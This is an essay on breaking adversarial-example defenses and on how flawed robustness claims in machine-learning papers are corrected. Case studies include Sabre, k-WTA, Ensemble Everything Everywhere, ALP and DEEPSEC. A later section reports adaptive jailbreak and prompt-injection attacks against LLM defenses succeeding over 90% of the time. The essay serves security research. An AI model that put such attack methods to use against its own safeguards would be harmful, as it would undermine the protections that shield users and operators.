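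The attack reduced the accuracy of the ordinary k-WTA network from 13.1% to 0%, and that of the adversarially trained one from 50.0% to 0.16%. The second result is more damaging because adversarial training by itself provides some real robustness, and adding k-WTA reduced that robustness. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the 2018 study had already found another defense with the same effect.

The break of *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* appeared in February 2020, about two months after ICLR accepted the paper. The preprint had been public for almost nine months, since May 25, 2019, so outsiders could have started looking for flaws before the conference accepted it. But without a reviewer's recommendation, someone would have had to decide that this preprint, out of all the others, deserved several days of work.

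An attack that cut accuracy to 0.16% might well have changed the minds of the three reviewers who had given the paper the top score, because it showed that the deliberately masked gradient was hiding a lack of robustness. A comment that only listed weaknesses in the evaluation would have been easier to dismiss, because Xiao and colleagues could have replied with longer runs of PGD. Those results would probably have looked reassuring, since the erratic loss would still have made PGD fail.

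Tramèr and colleagues broke four more ICLR 2020 defenses in the same paper. *Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy*, which changes the training loss, failed for a reason similar to k-WTA's: its gradients were a poor guide beyond the immediate surroundings of the image. They focused on the most important parts of *EMPIR* and attacked something close to the complete defense in *Mixup Inference*. In *Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, they found problems with the loss function used in the attack, and the defense had also been trained against attacks that were too weak. Breaking these four defenses and k-WTA in separate public comments would have required five different attacks.

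### Speed against checking

A public comment takes effect fastest because it can reach the reviewers before they decide. It also appears next to the reviews on the paper's page, where someone who looks up the defense is likely to see it. A reader who has only the paper won't see the comment, and would have to search for a break published elsewhere.

Because breaks are published in scattered places, researchers also repeat each other's work. *The Odds are Odd* claimed to catch 71.4% of adversarial examples with a detector that assumed the model's scores for such examples shift when someone adds noise. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, even after noise was added, and the detector caught none of the altered images. Hosseini and colleagues had independently presented a very similar attack in 2019. If both teams had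 checked a shared page of known breaks, the second might have spent its time on a defense that nobody had tested.

Nobody checks a comment before it appears, so mistakes can get through. An attacker can forget to keep pixels between 0 and 1, leave out part of the defense, or test a badly trained copy. Short notes and blog posts, such as Carlini's post announcing his break of Sabre, aren't reviewed either, and the figures in such notes can change. The first version of a note on the defense Ensemble Everything Everywhere, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), reported robust accuracy of 1% on CIFAR-100 and 4% on CIFAR-10. The later version, *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense* (2024), reported 14% and 11%.

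Peer review didn't prevent larger errors in the defense papers, though, and a reader who doubts a break can at least ask for the altered images. A sensible commenter therefore posts the images and the code along with the percentage, preferably after sending them to the authors, as Tramèr and colleagues did. Reviewers would be right to hesitate over a comment that gives only the percentage, because they would have to trust a stranger over the authors.

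### The freeze in November 2025

Public comments also expose a conference to abuse. On November 27, 2025, during the discussion phase for ICLR 2026, the organisers learned of a bug in OpenReview that revealed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour, but someone had already collected details of more than 10,000 submissions, 45% of the total, and the data was circulating online. ICLR received reports of people harassing reviewers and trying to bribe them.

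Early the next morning, the organisers found that someone had posted public comments on 600 papers naming their reviewers. According to ICLR's timeline, they removed the comments, blocked the commenter and froze all public comments. ICLR's 2026 guide had scheduled the public discussion from November 11 to December 3, so the freeze began five days before the planned end. An outsider still working on an attack lost those five days, about as long as Tramèr and colleagues needed for one defense.

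The other emergency measures affected attacks that outsiders had already posted. ICLR restored every review and score to its state at the start of the discussion, because the bug might have been in use since November 11. This reversed any change a reviewer had made during the discussion, whether lowering a score after seeing a working attack or raising one because of new experiments with a weak attack.

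ICLR also gave every paper a new area chair, who was to read the original reviews and the comments by authors and reviewers, then estimate how the discussion would have ended. ICLR's summary of the instructions doesn't mention comments from outsiders. A new area chair could still have considered an attack posted by an outsider, but would have been more likely to notice it if an author or reviewer had already responded.

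The organisers defended these steps as the best of several bad options, because restarting the review with new reviewers would have overloaded people and disrupted other conferences. They later reported that reviewers' opinions and acceptance were related much as in earlier years, and took this as a sign that the approach had worked. That is reassuring about the conference as a whole, but an average over 13,763 decisions can't show whether a few papers lost a crucial comment.

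ICLR has kept public comments for 2027, but outsiders will have nine days less to post them than the original 2026 schedule allowed.

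## How authors answer when their defense is broken

Authors who learn that someone has broken their defense can acknowledge the attack, argue that it falls outside their threat model, change the defense, or say nothing. They may also discover that the attack is wrong, as happened in late 2024 with one developed by two of the most experienced attackers in the field.

### Twelve acknowledgements and one silence

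Before submitting their 2020 paper, Tramèr and colleagues wrote to the researchers behind all thirteen defenses they had attacked. They offered to share their code or the adversarial examples so that each team could confirm the result on its own model. For twelve of the defenses, the researchers acknowledged that the attacks worked. Those behind the remaining one didn't reply to the original message, which may mean little, because the contact address on a paper can belong to a student who has since left.

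The attackers had made it fairly easy to agree with them. They tested each defense under the threat model its authors had chosen, so nobody could object that the attack changed the pixels too much or assumed too much knowledge. They claimed only that the original evaluations were inadequate, and wrote that the techniques might still have some merit, so a team could concede the attack without abandoning its idea. Readers have only the attackers' brief summary as evidence of the teams' acknowledgements, but the attackers released the code for every attack, so a team that disagreed could have pointed to any mistake.

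Tramèr and colleagues say they reported results for every defense they initially selected, which answers a sceptical author who might have suspected them of trying thirty and publishing only the thirteen that failed. They chose accepted defenses that each illustrated a clear concept. When two relied on the same idea or seemed likely to fail in the same situations, they took only one. Some of the defenses they selected still turned out to fail in similar ways, and they reported those too.

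Thirteen failures out of thirteen would be strong evidence about accepted defenses in general if the thirteen were a random sample. If 79% of accepted defenses were breakable, a random draw of thirteen would consist entirely of breakable ones only about 5% of the time:

0.79¹³ ≈ 0.05

A lower share would make the result even less likely. But the attackers deliberately chose a variety of defenses, so their sample can't be used to estimate a percentage. It does show that more than one kind of defense failed.

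### Four releases of Sabre

The exchange over Sabre, the IEEE S&P 2024 defense that filters out some of an image's frequencies before classifying it, took months and was much less friendly. Carlini describes it in his blog post and in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, so this account comes mainly from him. The paper's impossible figures had made him suspicious, but he and the authors, Diallo and Patras, argued mostly about code.

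Sabre's first code release had an unnecessary BPDA wrapper around the defense's image-cleaning step, which misdirected the attack. When Carlini removed the wrapper, Sabre's accuracy under attack fell to 0%. Diallo and Patras replied that this release had been incomplete, and published new code. Carlini didn't blame them for the bug, because researchers can easily introduce mistakes when they clean up code for release, but he objected that the new code added a component the paper had never described.

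This component rounded the pixel values, which hides the gradient, so the attack now needed BPDA. The code didn't apply it to the rounding. The function's name, "diff_round", suggests that the developers had written a differentiable form of rounding, which might explain why they saw no need for BPDA. Carlini again changed one line, wrapping the rounding in BPDA, and accuracy fell below baseline.

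The line of code that sets the rounding shows why this component mattered. It computes the number of decimal places d from the budget ε:

d = max(min(−⌊log₁₀(1.25ε)⌋ − 1, 1), 0)

The half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. Suppose ε in the code is the attacker's max-norm budget on the usual scale from 0 to 1. At 0.3, the standard budget for MNIST's handwritten digits, the formula gives d = 0, so every pixel becomes either 0 or 1. An attacker can raise a black pixel to 0.3, but rounding turns it black again. The attacker can change the rounded value only of pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8, and most pixels in MNIST are close to pure black or white.

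For photographs, with a budget of 8/255, the formula gives d = 1, so pixels are rounded to the nearest tenth. Raising a pixel from 0.44 to 0.46 then changes its rounded value from 0.4 to 0.5. The attacker's change of 0.02 becomes a change of 0.1 in the model's input, more than three times the budget. If pixel values were spread evenly, an attacker could push about 63% of them across a rounding threshold. Rounding could therefore protect images of digits quite well but do little for photographs, or even help the attacker.

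In late March 2024, Carlini sent this second attack to Diallo and Patras. They answered that the fix was also incomplete and needed another adjustment to work on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Over the next six weeks he emailed them six times, asking for code, a description of the adjustment, or the place in the paper that explained it. He received none of these. He also approached the conference's programme chairs without success, then published what he had in a post on May 6.

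The third release arrived in late May, after the conference had been due to begin. Its patch was about 300 lines long, and Carlini says the paper documented none of the changes. He switched off one line while computing the attack, and accuracy fell to 0% again. An attacker can leave out any part of the defense when searching for an adversarial example, as long as the finished image fools the complete defense.

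Diallo and Patras published a fourth release in early June. Carlini revised *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* on July 1 and reported breaking that release too. The abstract on the paper's listing page still covers only the first three breaks.

### What Diallo and Patras argued

Alongside the code changes, Diallo and Patras defended their evaluation. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* quotes their replies and answers them. Part of the disagreement was over their description of the evaluation as "adaptive", by which they said they meant taking the best result from several fixed attacks.

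Combining attacks this way is good practice, since an attacker only needs one of them to work. But it doesn't make any of them adaptive, a term the field reserves for attacks designed for the defense being tested. If they all follow the same misleading gradient, they can all fail.

Diallo and Patras also considered gradient-free attacks out of scope. Researchers can legitimately narrow a threat model, and these attacks take enough computation that a team might not want to run them on every test image. But a claim of white-box robustness already covers an attacker who ignores the gradients and looks only at the outputs. The reply is harder to understand because the paper used AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack unless it is run in the version for randomised models.

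The defense would still be broken even if gradient-free attacks, whose inclusion was disputed, were out of scope. Carlini's first three breaks made one-line changes to the existing attack, which follows gradients.

The argument over missing components was more serious. Diallo and Patras said they had left some details out of the paper because these weren't fundamental to the method and space was limited. Carlini replied that if the rounding wasn't necessary, Sabre should have been secure without it, and if it was, the paper should have described it. The first release had no rounding, and its accuracy fell to 0% under attack.

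The effect of rounding on MNIST makes it hard to accept that the authors thought of it as an ordinary implementation choice, like the number format in which a program stores its results. Rounding turns every pixel pure black or pure white, which cancels most of the changes an attacker can make, so it could account for a large part of the defense's robustness. The authors could have checked this by measuring accuracy with and without it. Lack of space doesn't explain why the first code release also left rounding out, since a code repository has no page limit.

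Diallo and Patras made a stronger argument when they said that a theoretical bound doesn't guarantee that an attack will find the adversarial example. A proof that adversarial examples exist may not show how to find one, so an attack can fail even though the proof is correct. But the bound that Carlini used against Sabre includes a specific example, the solid grey image, so an attack doesn't need to search for one.

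If the attack missed changes that were known to exist, the figure was high because the attack was weak. Diallo and Patras therefore explained why the figure was too high, and their explanation gives no reason to believe the figure.

### Why a changing defense is hard to test

A robustness claim applies to one particular model, so a changed model needs its own evidence. Readers of the published paper couldn't tell whether Diallo and Patras produced its results with the first release or with later code. If they used the first release, the results came from a test with a misplaced wrapper. If they used later code, the results came from a defense that the paper didn't fully describe and that nobody outside the team had been able to examine.

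Carlini compared the paper to a hydra because each time he broke the defense, it gained another component that he had to evaluate. People who build secure systems are supposed to fix the flaws others find, but a fix that stops the previous attack may have no effect on the next one. Suppose half of all changes to a defense disrupt the existing attack code without making the model any harder to fool. A team that keeps trying changes will then need two attempts, on average, to find one that makes the old attack fail, and the robust accuracy it measures with that attack will be misleadingly high.

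Breaking a defense can also take more work than answering the break. Each break in the Sabre exchange required changing only one line of code, but Carlini first had to get the code, understand what was new and work out which line mattered. Diallo and Patras could answer by announcing a further fix, and during the six weeks when they hadn't shared it, Carlini could neither confirm nor refute their claims.

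Software could take over some of this repeated testing. Carlini's 2025 benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, measured how well language-model agents could break adversarial example defenses without human help. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of defenses written as exercises, but only 37% of real ones. An agent that broke a new release within hours would save a human attacker some work, but the other 63% of real defenses may have survived only because the agents weren't capable enough to break them.

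Authors can avoid this problem when they revise a defense by giving the new version its own name, publishing the code and trained model together, and stating the accuracy they claim on each dataset and budget. They can also leave the old version online with a note that it failed. Zimmermann did something similar as an attacker when he reported the original and retrained versions of Adv-BNN separately.

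The number of breaks, though, is an unfair measure of how badly authors behaved. Diallo and Patras released code that Carlini could test. A team that releases nothing and answers no emails may never have its defense broken.

### When the attackers exceeded the budget

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defense inspired by human vision. It gives the model several versions of an image at once, at resolutions from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, each with added noise and small random shifts. It also collects predictions from the network's intermediate layers, because an attack that fools the final layer often doesn't fool earlier ones.

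Averaging these predictions would let one badly fooled layer override the rest. Suppose two layers score an image 5 for "dog" and 0 for "car", while a third, which the attacker has fooled, gives 0 and 20. The average scores are 3.3 and 6.7, so the answer is "car". The paper's method, CrossMax, first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, which gives 0 and −5 for the first two layers and −20 and 0 for the third. It then subtracts each label's highest score from all of that label's scores, which changes nothing here because both highest scores are 0. Finally, it takes the middle score for each label, or the score at another chosen rank. The middle scores are 0 for "dog" and −5 for "car", so the answer is "dog", which is correct.

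The layer that supplies the middle value can change as the attacker alters the image, so the gradient may describe one layer at one step and a different layer at the next. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended the layer to change, and described this as a game of cat and mouse. In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, released on November 22, 2024, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr attributed severe gradient masking to the method of combining predictions, together with the randomness. Fort and Lakshminarayanan presented the defense as a poster at a NeurIPS workshop that year.

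The critics' first figures were close to zero on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. But their attack had changed the images by far more than the budget allowed. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the error to the way the code repeated PGD. The attack ran PGD up to 20 times in succession. Within each run, the code correctly kept every pixel within 8/255 of the image at the start of the run. But from the second run onwards, that image was the output of the previous run, and the code treated it as the original. After n runs, the only remaining limit was

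‖xₙ − x₀‖∞ ≤ n · 8/255

where x₀ is the true original. Fort reran the code and measured changes of about 15.8/255 after two runs, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. In one of the images he shows, the change reached 83/255, almost a third of the whole brightness scale, and the noise is obvious.

With 20 runs, a pixel could move by up to 160/255, or 0.63. The limit passes 0.5 at the sixteenth run, and from then on the attacker could have turned any image solid grey. No model that has to classify every input could do well against changes that large. That fact exposed Sabre's figures as impossible, and here it means that this model's failure is not evidence about its robustness at 8/255.

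Comparing each finished image with the untouched original would have revealed the mistake. But critics, like a defense's authors, are pleased to get the result they want, and even Carlini and Tramèr had little reason to look for a bug when their attack succeeded as they expected.

Fort found the bug by reproducing the attack with his own code, which tracked the size of the changes. When his results didn't match the critics', he examined their private repository. Zhang confirmed the error by email on December 10, 18 days after the first version of the critics' paper. Two days later, Tramèr publicly called it "an unfortunate mistake" and apologised. On February 4, 2025, the critics issued a corrected version that explained the bug and thanked Fort.

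| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fort and Lakshminarayanan, with AutoAttack | about 72% | about 48% |
| Critics' starting figures | 62% | 48% |
| Critics' first version, with the bug | 4% | 1% |
| Critics' corrected version | 11% | 14% |
| Fort, preliminary, on a stronger model | – | over 20% |

Fort was right that the near-zero accuracy depended on excessive changes. He also complained that the critics had tested a demonstration version of the defense. His own preliminary test used a stronger model built from all 54 layers of a large network, so the figures of 14% and over 20% describe different models and needn't contradict each other.

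Both figures are still well below 48%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had presented 48% as 5 percentage points better than the best dedicated approach on CIFAR-100, which puts that approach at about 43%. They had also reported about 78% on CIFAR-10 and 51% on CIFAR-100 after adding light adversarial training, but Fort's preliminary figure and the critics' starting figures of 62% and 48% don't apply to that version. For the version without adversarial training, the correction changes "almost no robustness" to "some robustness". By Fort's own figure, that version may still have less than half the accuracy of the approach it was supposed to surpass.

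### When people are fooled as well

Fort then turned to the threat model, arguing that some of the attacks that stayed within 8/255 had changed what people saw in the picture. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two altered images and a short list of possible labels. Most people said the first image, originally a house, showed a road, which was also the model's label. In the second, they saw a mountain where there had originally been sea.

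If an attack turns a house into a road, "road" is the correct label and the result isn't an adversarial example. Researchers adopted the 8/255 limit on the assumption that changes within it don't alter what a picture shows, but this could be wrong for some tiny, blurry photographs. The objection that an attack changed what the picture shows is therefore reasonable and, unlike an appeal to secrecy or cost, can be tested by showing the images to people.

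Two images can't show how often attacks change what people see. The short list of labels may have pushed people towards the model's answer, and Fort doesn't report what the audience called the unaltered pictures. He writes that attacks affected human perception "not infrequently", but gives no number. If accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100 were exactly 20%, the model would misclassify 80 of every 100 attacked images. For accuracy to reach the claimed 48%, people would have to agree with the model's label on 28 of those 80, or 35%. A convincing study would take a random sample of successful attacks, show people the original and altered versions of each image, and offer them the full set of labels.

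Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from the hypothesis that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. Breaking such a model should count against the hypothesis. But if researchers discount every successful attack that looks meaningful, without checking whether it also changes people's answers, hardly any result could refute the hypothesis.

### Responses in 2025 and 2026

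Researchers now face similar disputes over defenses for large language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defenses against jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce content it should refuse, and prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material the model processes for a user. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most defenses, while most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

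Attacks from a fixed collection succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of these defenses, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The over 500 entrants in an online competition also found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching, so the weaknesses didn't depend on one attack program.

Nasr and colleagues expected a dispute over how much computing power an attacker should have. They gave their attackers a large amount because they wanted to know whether each defense worked, not how much computation it took to break. They accept that a defense can rely on forcing attackers to do too much computation, as encryption does, but argue that needing a cluster of processors for 24 hours isn't a serious obstacle. An operator who expects only casual misuse might still value a defense that takes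 this much computation to break, but its authors would need to state the amount and claim only that much protection.

These tests have no ε, so attackers can't make the mistake that spoiled the first evaluation of *Ensemble everything everywhere*, but they can count false successes. The tests often use a program to detect forbidden content, and an attack may cause it to record a success when the model has done nothing harmful. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to rule this out. They later published the study at USENIX Security 2026, a leading computer-security conference.

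Some designers of newer defenses have accepted the general result. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) write that earlier defenses, which kept attack success rates near zero, collapse when an attacker can adapt to them. They attribute part of the problem to defenses learning to recognise particular attack patterns instead of checking whether an instruction is relevant to the user's task. But they are proposing a replacement and have something to gain from the failure of earlier work, so their view is little evidence of how the designers of the twelve defenses see their own results.

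Other researchers have changed what they design a defense to do. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) write in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that recent systems no longer rely on training a model to refuse malicious instructions. Instead, they place a fixed set of rules between the model and the actions it can take, such as sending an email. The rules are supposed to block forbidden actions even if an attacker deceives the model. Critics can then test whether a forbidden action gets through, which is more definite than testing a model's general ability to resist deception.

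Several of these systems reportedly stop nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for models that use tools. Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching on the same benchmark, whose fixed attacks had made both defenses look almost perfect. A near-zero attack success rate on AgentDojo therefore doesn't by itself show that the new rules hold against an attacker who has read them.

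## What happens to the published paper

Twelve of the thirteen teams that Tramèr and colleagues contacted accepted that the attacks on their defenses worked, but acknowledging this by email doesn't change the published paper. Someone has to correct the paper or attach a notice to it for its readers to learn about the break. Who may do that depends on where the paper appeared, and the big machine-learning conferences leave it mostly to the authors.

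### Ways to correct a paper

Authors can withdraw a paper before publication. NeurIPS allows this at any point during review. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes the proceedings of many computing conferences, sets more conditions: the authors must give a reason, every co-author must agree without pressure from the others, and the conference's programme chairs must consent (ACM 2018, last updated 2022).

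Withdrawing a submission doesn't remove its preprint, the copy that authors post online themselves. They can replace a preprint with a revised version at any time, and the earlier versions normally stay available. The critics of *Ensemble everything everywhere* corrected their own attack this way. They didn't need approval to make the change, and nobody could have forced them to make it.

The mildest measure is a correction notice beside the unchanged paper. ACM calls it an erratum if the publisher made the mistake and a corrigendum if the authors did. The authors have to request either notice, and all of them have to approve a corrigendum. ACM normally issues these notices only for fairly minor errors that don't change the paper's conclusions, such as a missing funding source.

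Publishers retract a paper to tell readers not to rely on its findings. ACM keeps a retracted paper online but prints "Retracted" on every page, adds a notice with the reason, and stops showing how often people have downloaded or cited it. ACM's director of publications or its ethics committee can retract a paper for an honest error as well as for misconduct. Anyone with credible evidence that someone violated an ACM policy can report it. The retraction policy doesn't describe a similar route for an outsider who has found an honest mistake.

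Some journals also publish expressions of concern, which warn readers about serious doubts that the editors haven't yet resolved. Such a notice would suit a defense whose authors say a fix is coming. ACM's policy doesn't include these notices. Its only other measure is removal, which it reserves for rare cases such as a court order or an error that endangers the public.

NeurIPS can act against the authors' wishes, but its rules for doing so concern conduct. It may investigate a breach of its Code of Ethics even after publication, and the penalties can include revoking the paper's publication status. It reserves the same right to investigate under its separate Code of Conduct, which covers plagiarism, fraud and reproducibility. The Code of Ethics asks authors to supply enough information for others to reproduce their results, so leaving out part of a defense might be a breach, but an honest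 bug in the attack code probably wouldn't be.

Conferences have few other ways to correct a published paper, according to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) in *Position*, which argues for a new way to correct machine-learning research. They write that the largest conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, have no editorial board that could remove a clearly flawed paper after acceptance, and no way for authors or trusted outsiders to attach an erratum. Nothing can compel authors to withdraw a paper over an error, and they rarely withdraw one voluntarily after acceptance, even when they admit the mistake. Schaeffer and colleagues blame the fact that a conference's organisers change from year to year, whereas a journal has permanent editors.

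### False when printed, or overtaken later

Carlini writes that most defenses in security eventually get broken, usually by an interesting new attack, and he doesn't think there is anything wrong with that. He objects to papers whose claims were already impossible at publication. On this view, a paper that reports a sound test doesn't need correcting just because someone later invents a better one.

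This is harder to apply than it sounds, because an attack doesn't create the weakness it finds. If a new attack lowers a model's accuracy from 60% to 5%, the model was just as weak on the day the paper came out, and the sentence "this defense is robust" was false all along. But the paper's report of its own experiment may have been true. Let r be the robust accuracy printed in the paper, m the figure that the described test gives when someone runs it correctly, and t the accuracy under the best possible attack. Then

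t ≤ m

If r equals m and t is much lower, the paper described its test accurately, but the test was too weak. If r differs from m, the paper described its own test incorrectly, which is an error whether or not anyone finds a better attack.

Sabre's 60% accuracy at a budget of 0.5 is an error of the second kind, since no correctly run attack could have left accuracy that high. *Error Correcting Output Codes* probably is too. Numerical rounding seems to have corrupted the gradients its attacks followed, so the attacks weren't the ones the paper described, although its authors had no obvious reason to suspect this. By contrast, BPDA broke some of the ICLR 2018 defenses, and their authors couldn't have used it because it was first published in the paper that broke them.

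A faulty proof is easier to classify, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on which attacks people know. Schaeffer and colleagues cite an ICML 2022 Outstanding Paper that claimed condensing a dataset helps protect privacy. Carlini, Feldman and Nasr replied in a preprint that one of the proof's assumptions was stronger than its conclusion, which would mean the theorem never supported the claim.

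Authors who failed to try an old attack are the hardest to judge. The k-Winners-Take-All paper may have reported its PGD results correctly, so that r equals m, but it didn't include an attack that works without gradients. Uesato and colleagues had published one in 2018, a year before the paper's preprint. Conferences already set cut-off dates for comparisons with recent work. NeurIPS (2025) generally treated papers that appeared online after March 1 of that year as concurrent with its submissions, and didn't expect authors to compare their work with them. The same kind of cut-off could separate attacks that authors should have known about from those they couldn't be blamed for missing.

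An attack's publication date alone can't settle whether a paper should have tested against it, because nobody can run every published attack. It also matters whether the defense itself gave a reason to try the omitted attack. k-WTA clearly did, because it masks gradients on purpose.

If a defense was broken only by an attack developed after publication, the paper only needs a link to that attack. If the authors skipped an obvious attack that already existed, they should also narrow the claim and report the lower robustness figure. If a measurement was wrong, it should be corrected, and if the main claim depends on it, there is a reasonable case for retraction.

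Rules like ACM's make the middle cases hard to handle. A corrigendum is normally for mistakes that don't change the conclusions, and a fall from 50% to almost zero overturns them. A retraction covers the whole paper, so retracting *Error Correcting Output Codes* would also mark its theorem and its results on ordinary images as unreliable, although the attacks didn't test those. Because publishers retract papers for misconduct as well as honest errors, authors may fear that readers will suspect misconduct. That fear gives authors a reason to dispute a break they might otherwise accept.

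### Adversarial Logit Pairing

The argument over *Adversarial Logit Pairing* shows how much can depend on the settings of a familiar attack. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, proposed training a model to give similar answers to an image and to its adversarial version. Logits are the scores that a model computes for the labels before turning them into probabilities. As Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye write it, Adversarial Logit Pairing (ALP) makes the following quantity as small as possible:

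L(x, y) + λ · D(f(x), f(x + δ))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the image x with the correct label y. In the second term, f gives the logits, δ is the change an attack finds, D measures the distance between the logits before and after the attack, and λ sets the weight of that distance. If an attack changes the logits for two labels from (5, 1) to (2, 3) and D is the sum of the squared differences, the distance is 9 + 4 = 13.

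Kannan and colleagues reported state-of-the-art results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Under a white-box PGD attack with a budget of 16/255, twice the usual one, accuracy rose from 1.5% with an earlier form of adversarial training to 27.9% with ALP. The attack was targeted, meaning that it tried to make the model give one particular wrong label. Robustness to a targeted attack is a weaker claim than robustness to an attack that can succeed with any wrong label.

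Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested a model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps in the released evaluation code from 20 to 100 significantly reduced accuracy. They then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. The model gave the attacker's chosen label 98.6% of the time and the correct one 0.6%. When the attacker aimed for any wrong label, accuracy was 0.1%.

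Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around test images and found that adversarial logit pairing sometimes made the loss surface bumpier. The PGD attack needed more steps than on an undefended model, but it eventually succeeded. Stopping the attack after 20 steps could therefore make a vulnerable model look robust.

Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in private correspondence. They added that the figures in their paper came from different, unreleased models, which they were investigating. Engstrom and colleagues had shown that the released model wasn't robust, but only someone with the unreleased models could check the published figure of 27.9%. Engstrom and colleagues could not have broken the defense without the released model, and they thanked Kannan and colleagues for releasing it.

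The claim that ALP does nothing would also need correcting. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) pointed out that Engstrom and colleagues had tested only one ImageNet model, whose training used adversarial images only in the pairing term. Kannan and colleagues had mainly recommended combining ALP with adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues tested several combinations, along with clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, two methods from the same paper that need less computation because they don't use adversarial examples during training. Nobody had released models for those two methods, so they trained their own.

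| Model | Accuracy under a short PGD attack | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing, MNIST | 62.4% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing, MNIST | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| ALP on ordinary images, CIFAR-10 | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training on half the images, CIFAR-10 | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| ALP model released by Kannan and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet | 31.8% | 3.6% |
| Adversarial training alone, Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 16.3% |
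| ALP with adversarial training, Tiny ImageNet | 25.4% | 16.5% |

The two methods that need little compute offered no real protection. ALP kept some robustness and did a little better than adversarial training in some comparisons, but by much less than originally claimed. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, its lead in the last two rows is 0.2 percentage points, or two of the 1,000 images Mosbach and colleagues tested. ALP also had lower accuracy on ordinary images, 37.0% compared with 41.2%. Even where the lead was larger, the researchers couldn't tell whether ALP had made the model more robust or only harder to attack.

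Mosbach and colleagues' results for logit squeezing on MNIST make it difficult to decide what counts as an untried old attack. The short attack took 40 steps and left accuracy at 70.6%. Taking 200 larger steps lowered it to 39.0% with five times the computation, and one could reasonably have expected authors to try that. Mosbach and colleagues reached 5.0% by repeating the 200 steps from 10,000 random starting points, which is up to two million steps per image, or 50,000 times as many as in the short attack.

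Repetition on that scale can find adversarial examples that a single run almost never finds. If one run succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each run has a 0.05% chance of success, 10,000 runs have a more than 99% chance of at least one success. It would be harsh to call a paper wrong for not doing that many runs. But the authors still missed the warning sign from the test that takes less compute, so it would be fair to correct the paper by stating that the evaluation was too short and giving the lower figures.

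ALP's public record includes no such correction. The preprint's abstract still gives the improvement from 1.5% to 27.9%. Both evaluations cite the work as a preprint, and neither mentions a withdrawal from NeurIPS 2018 or any other conference.

### When the evaluation itself is the product

A flawed comparison can misrepresent many defenses at once. At IEEE S&P 2019, Ling and colleagues presented DEEPSEC, a platform in which they reimplemented many attacks and defenses to compare them under the same conditions. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, supported that goal but concluded that the results were fundamentally flawed.

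DEEPSEC created its adversarial examples on an undefended model and then tested the defended models on them. This is a transfer attack, which is a weak test of a defense, but the paper described the setting as white-box. Carlini thought the paper's conclusions might hold if they were limited to attackers who never see or query the defended model. Ling and colleagues could have made that change by revising the description, without running new experiments.

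Other problems needed new code. The simplest attack on the platform, which takes a single gradient step, succeeded 30.4% of the time on MNIST at a budget of 0.3. Carlini's own version succeeded 66% of the time on the same model. He ran DEEPSEC's version sixteen times and got an average of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, so his 66% lies almost five standard deviations above the average and chance can't explain the gap. The paper reported no such variation. If two attacks both vary this much and each runs once, their results have to differ by about 19 points to be significant at the usual 5% level:

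1.96 · √2 · 6.8 ≈ 19

Ling and colleagues had also changed the defense they attributed to Madry and colleagues. They trained it partly on ordinary images, used a smaller model and stopped after 20 passes through the data, although Carlini says it needs 83. They then found that a weaker form of adversarial training worked better, which contradicted earlier studies.

DEEPSEC rated defenses by their average result across attacks. If a defense stops nine attacks completely and a tenth always succeeds, its average is 90%, but an attacker will use the tenth. Another comparison used different sets of images for two related attacks. The first had a success rate of 39%, measured only on the 134 images on which it had already fooled the undefended model. The second had a rate of 16.3%, measured on all 1,000. The first seemed stronger, but it succeeded on about 52 images and the second on about 163.

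Some of DEEPSEC's attack budgets were also unreasonably large. With a budget of 0.6, an attacker can brighten a black pixel to 0.6 and darken a white one to 0.4, so every pixel can reach any value from 0.4 to 0.6, which is enough to draw a faint copy of any other image. Yet DEEPSEC reported that attacks with this budget succeeded less often on MNIST than attacks with a budget of 0.2.

DEEPSEC's weak attacks made many defenses look too good. But Carlini also objected that DEEPSEC tested defenses against kinds of change they had never been claimed to resist, which unfairly made them look worse.

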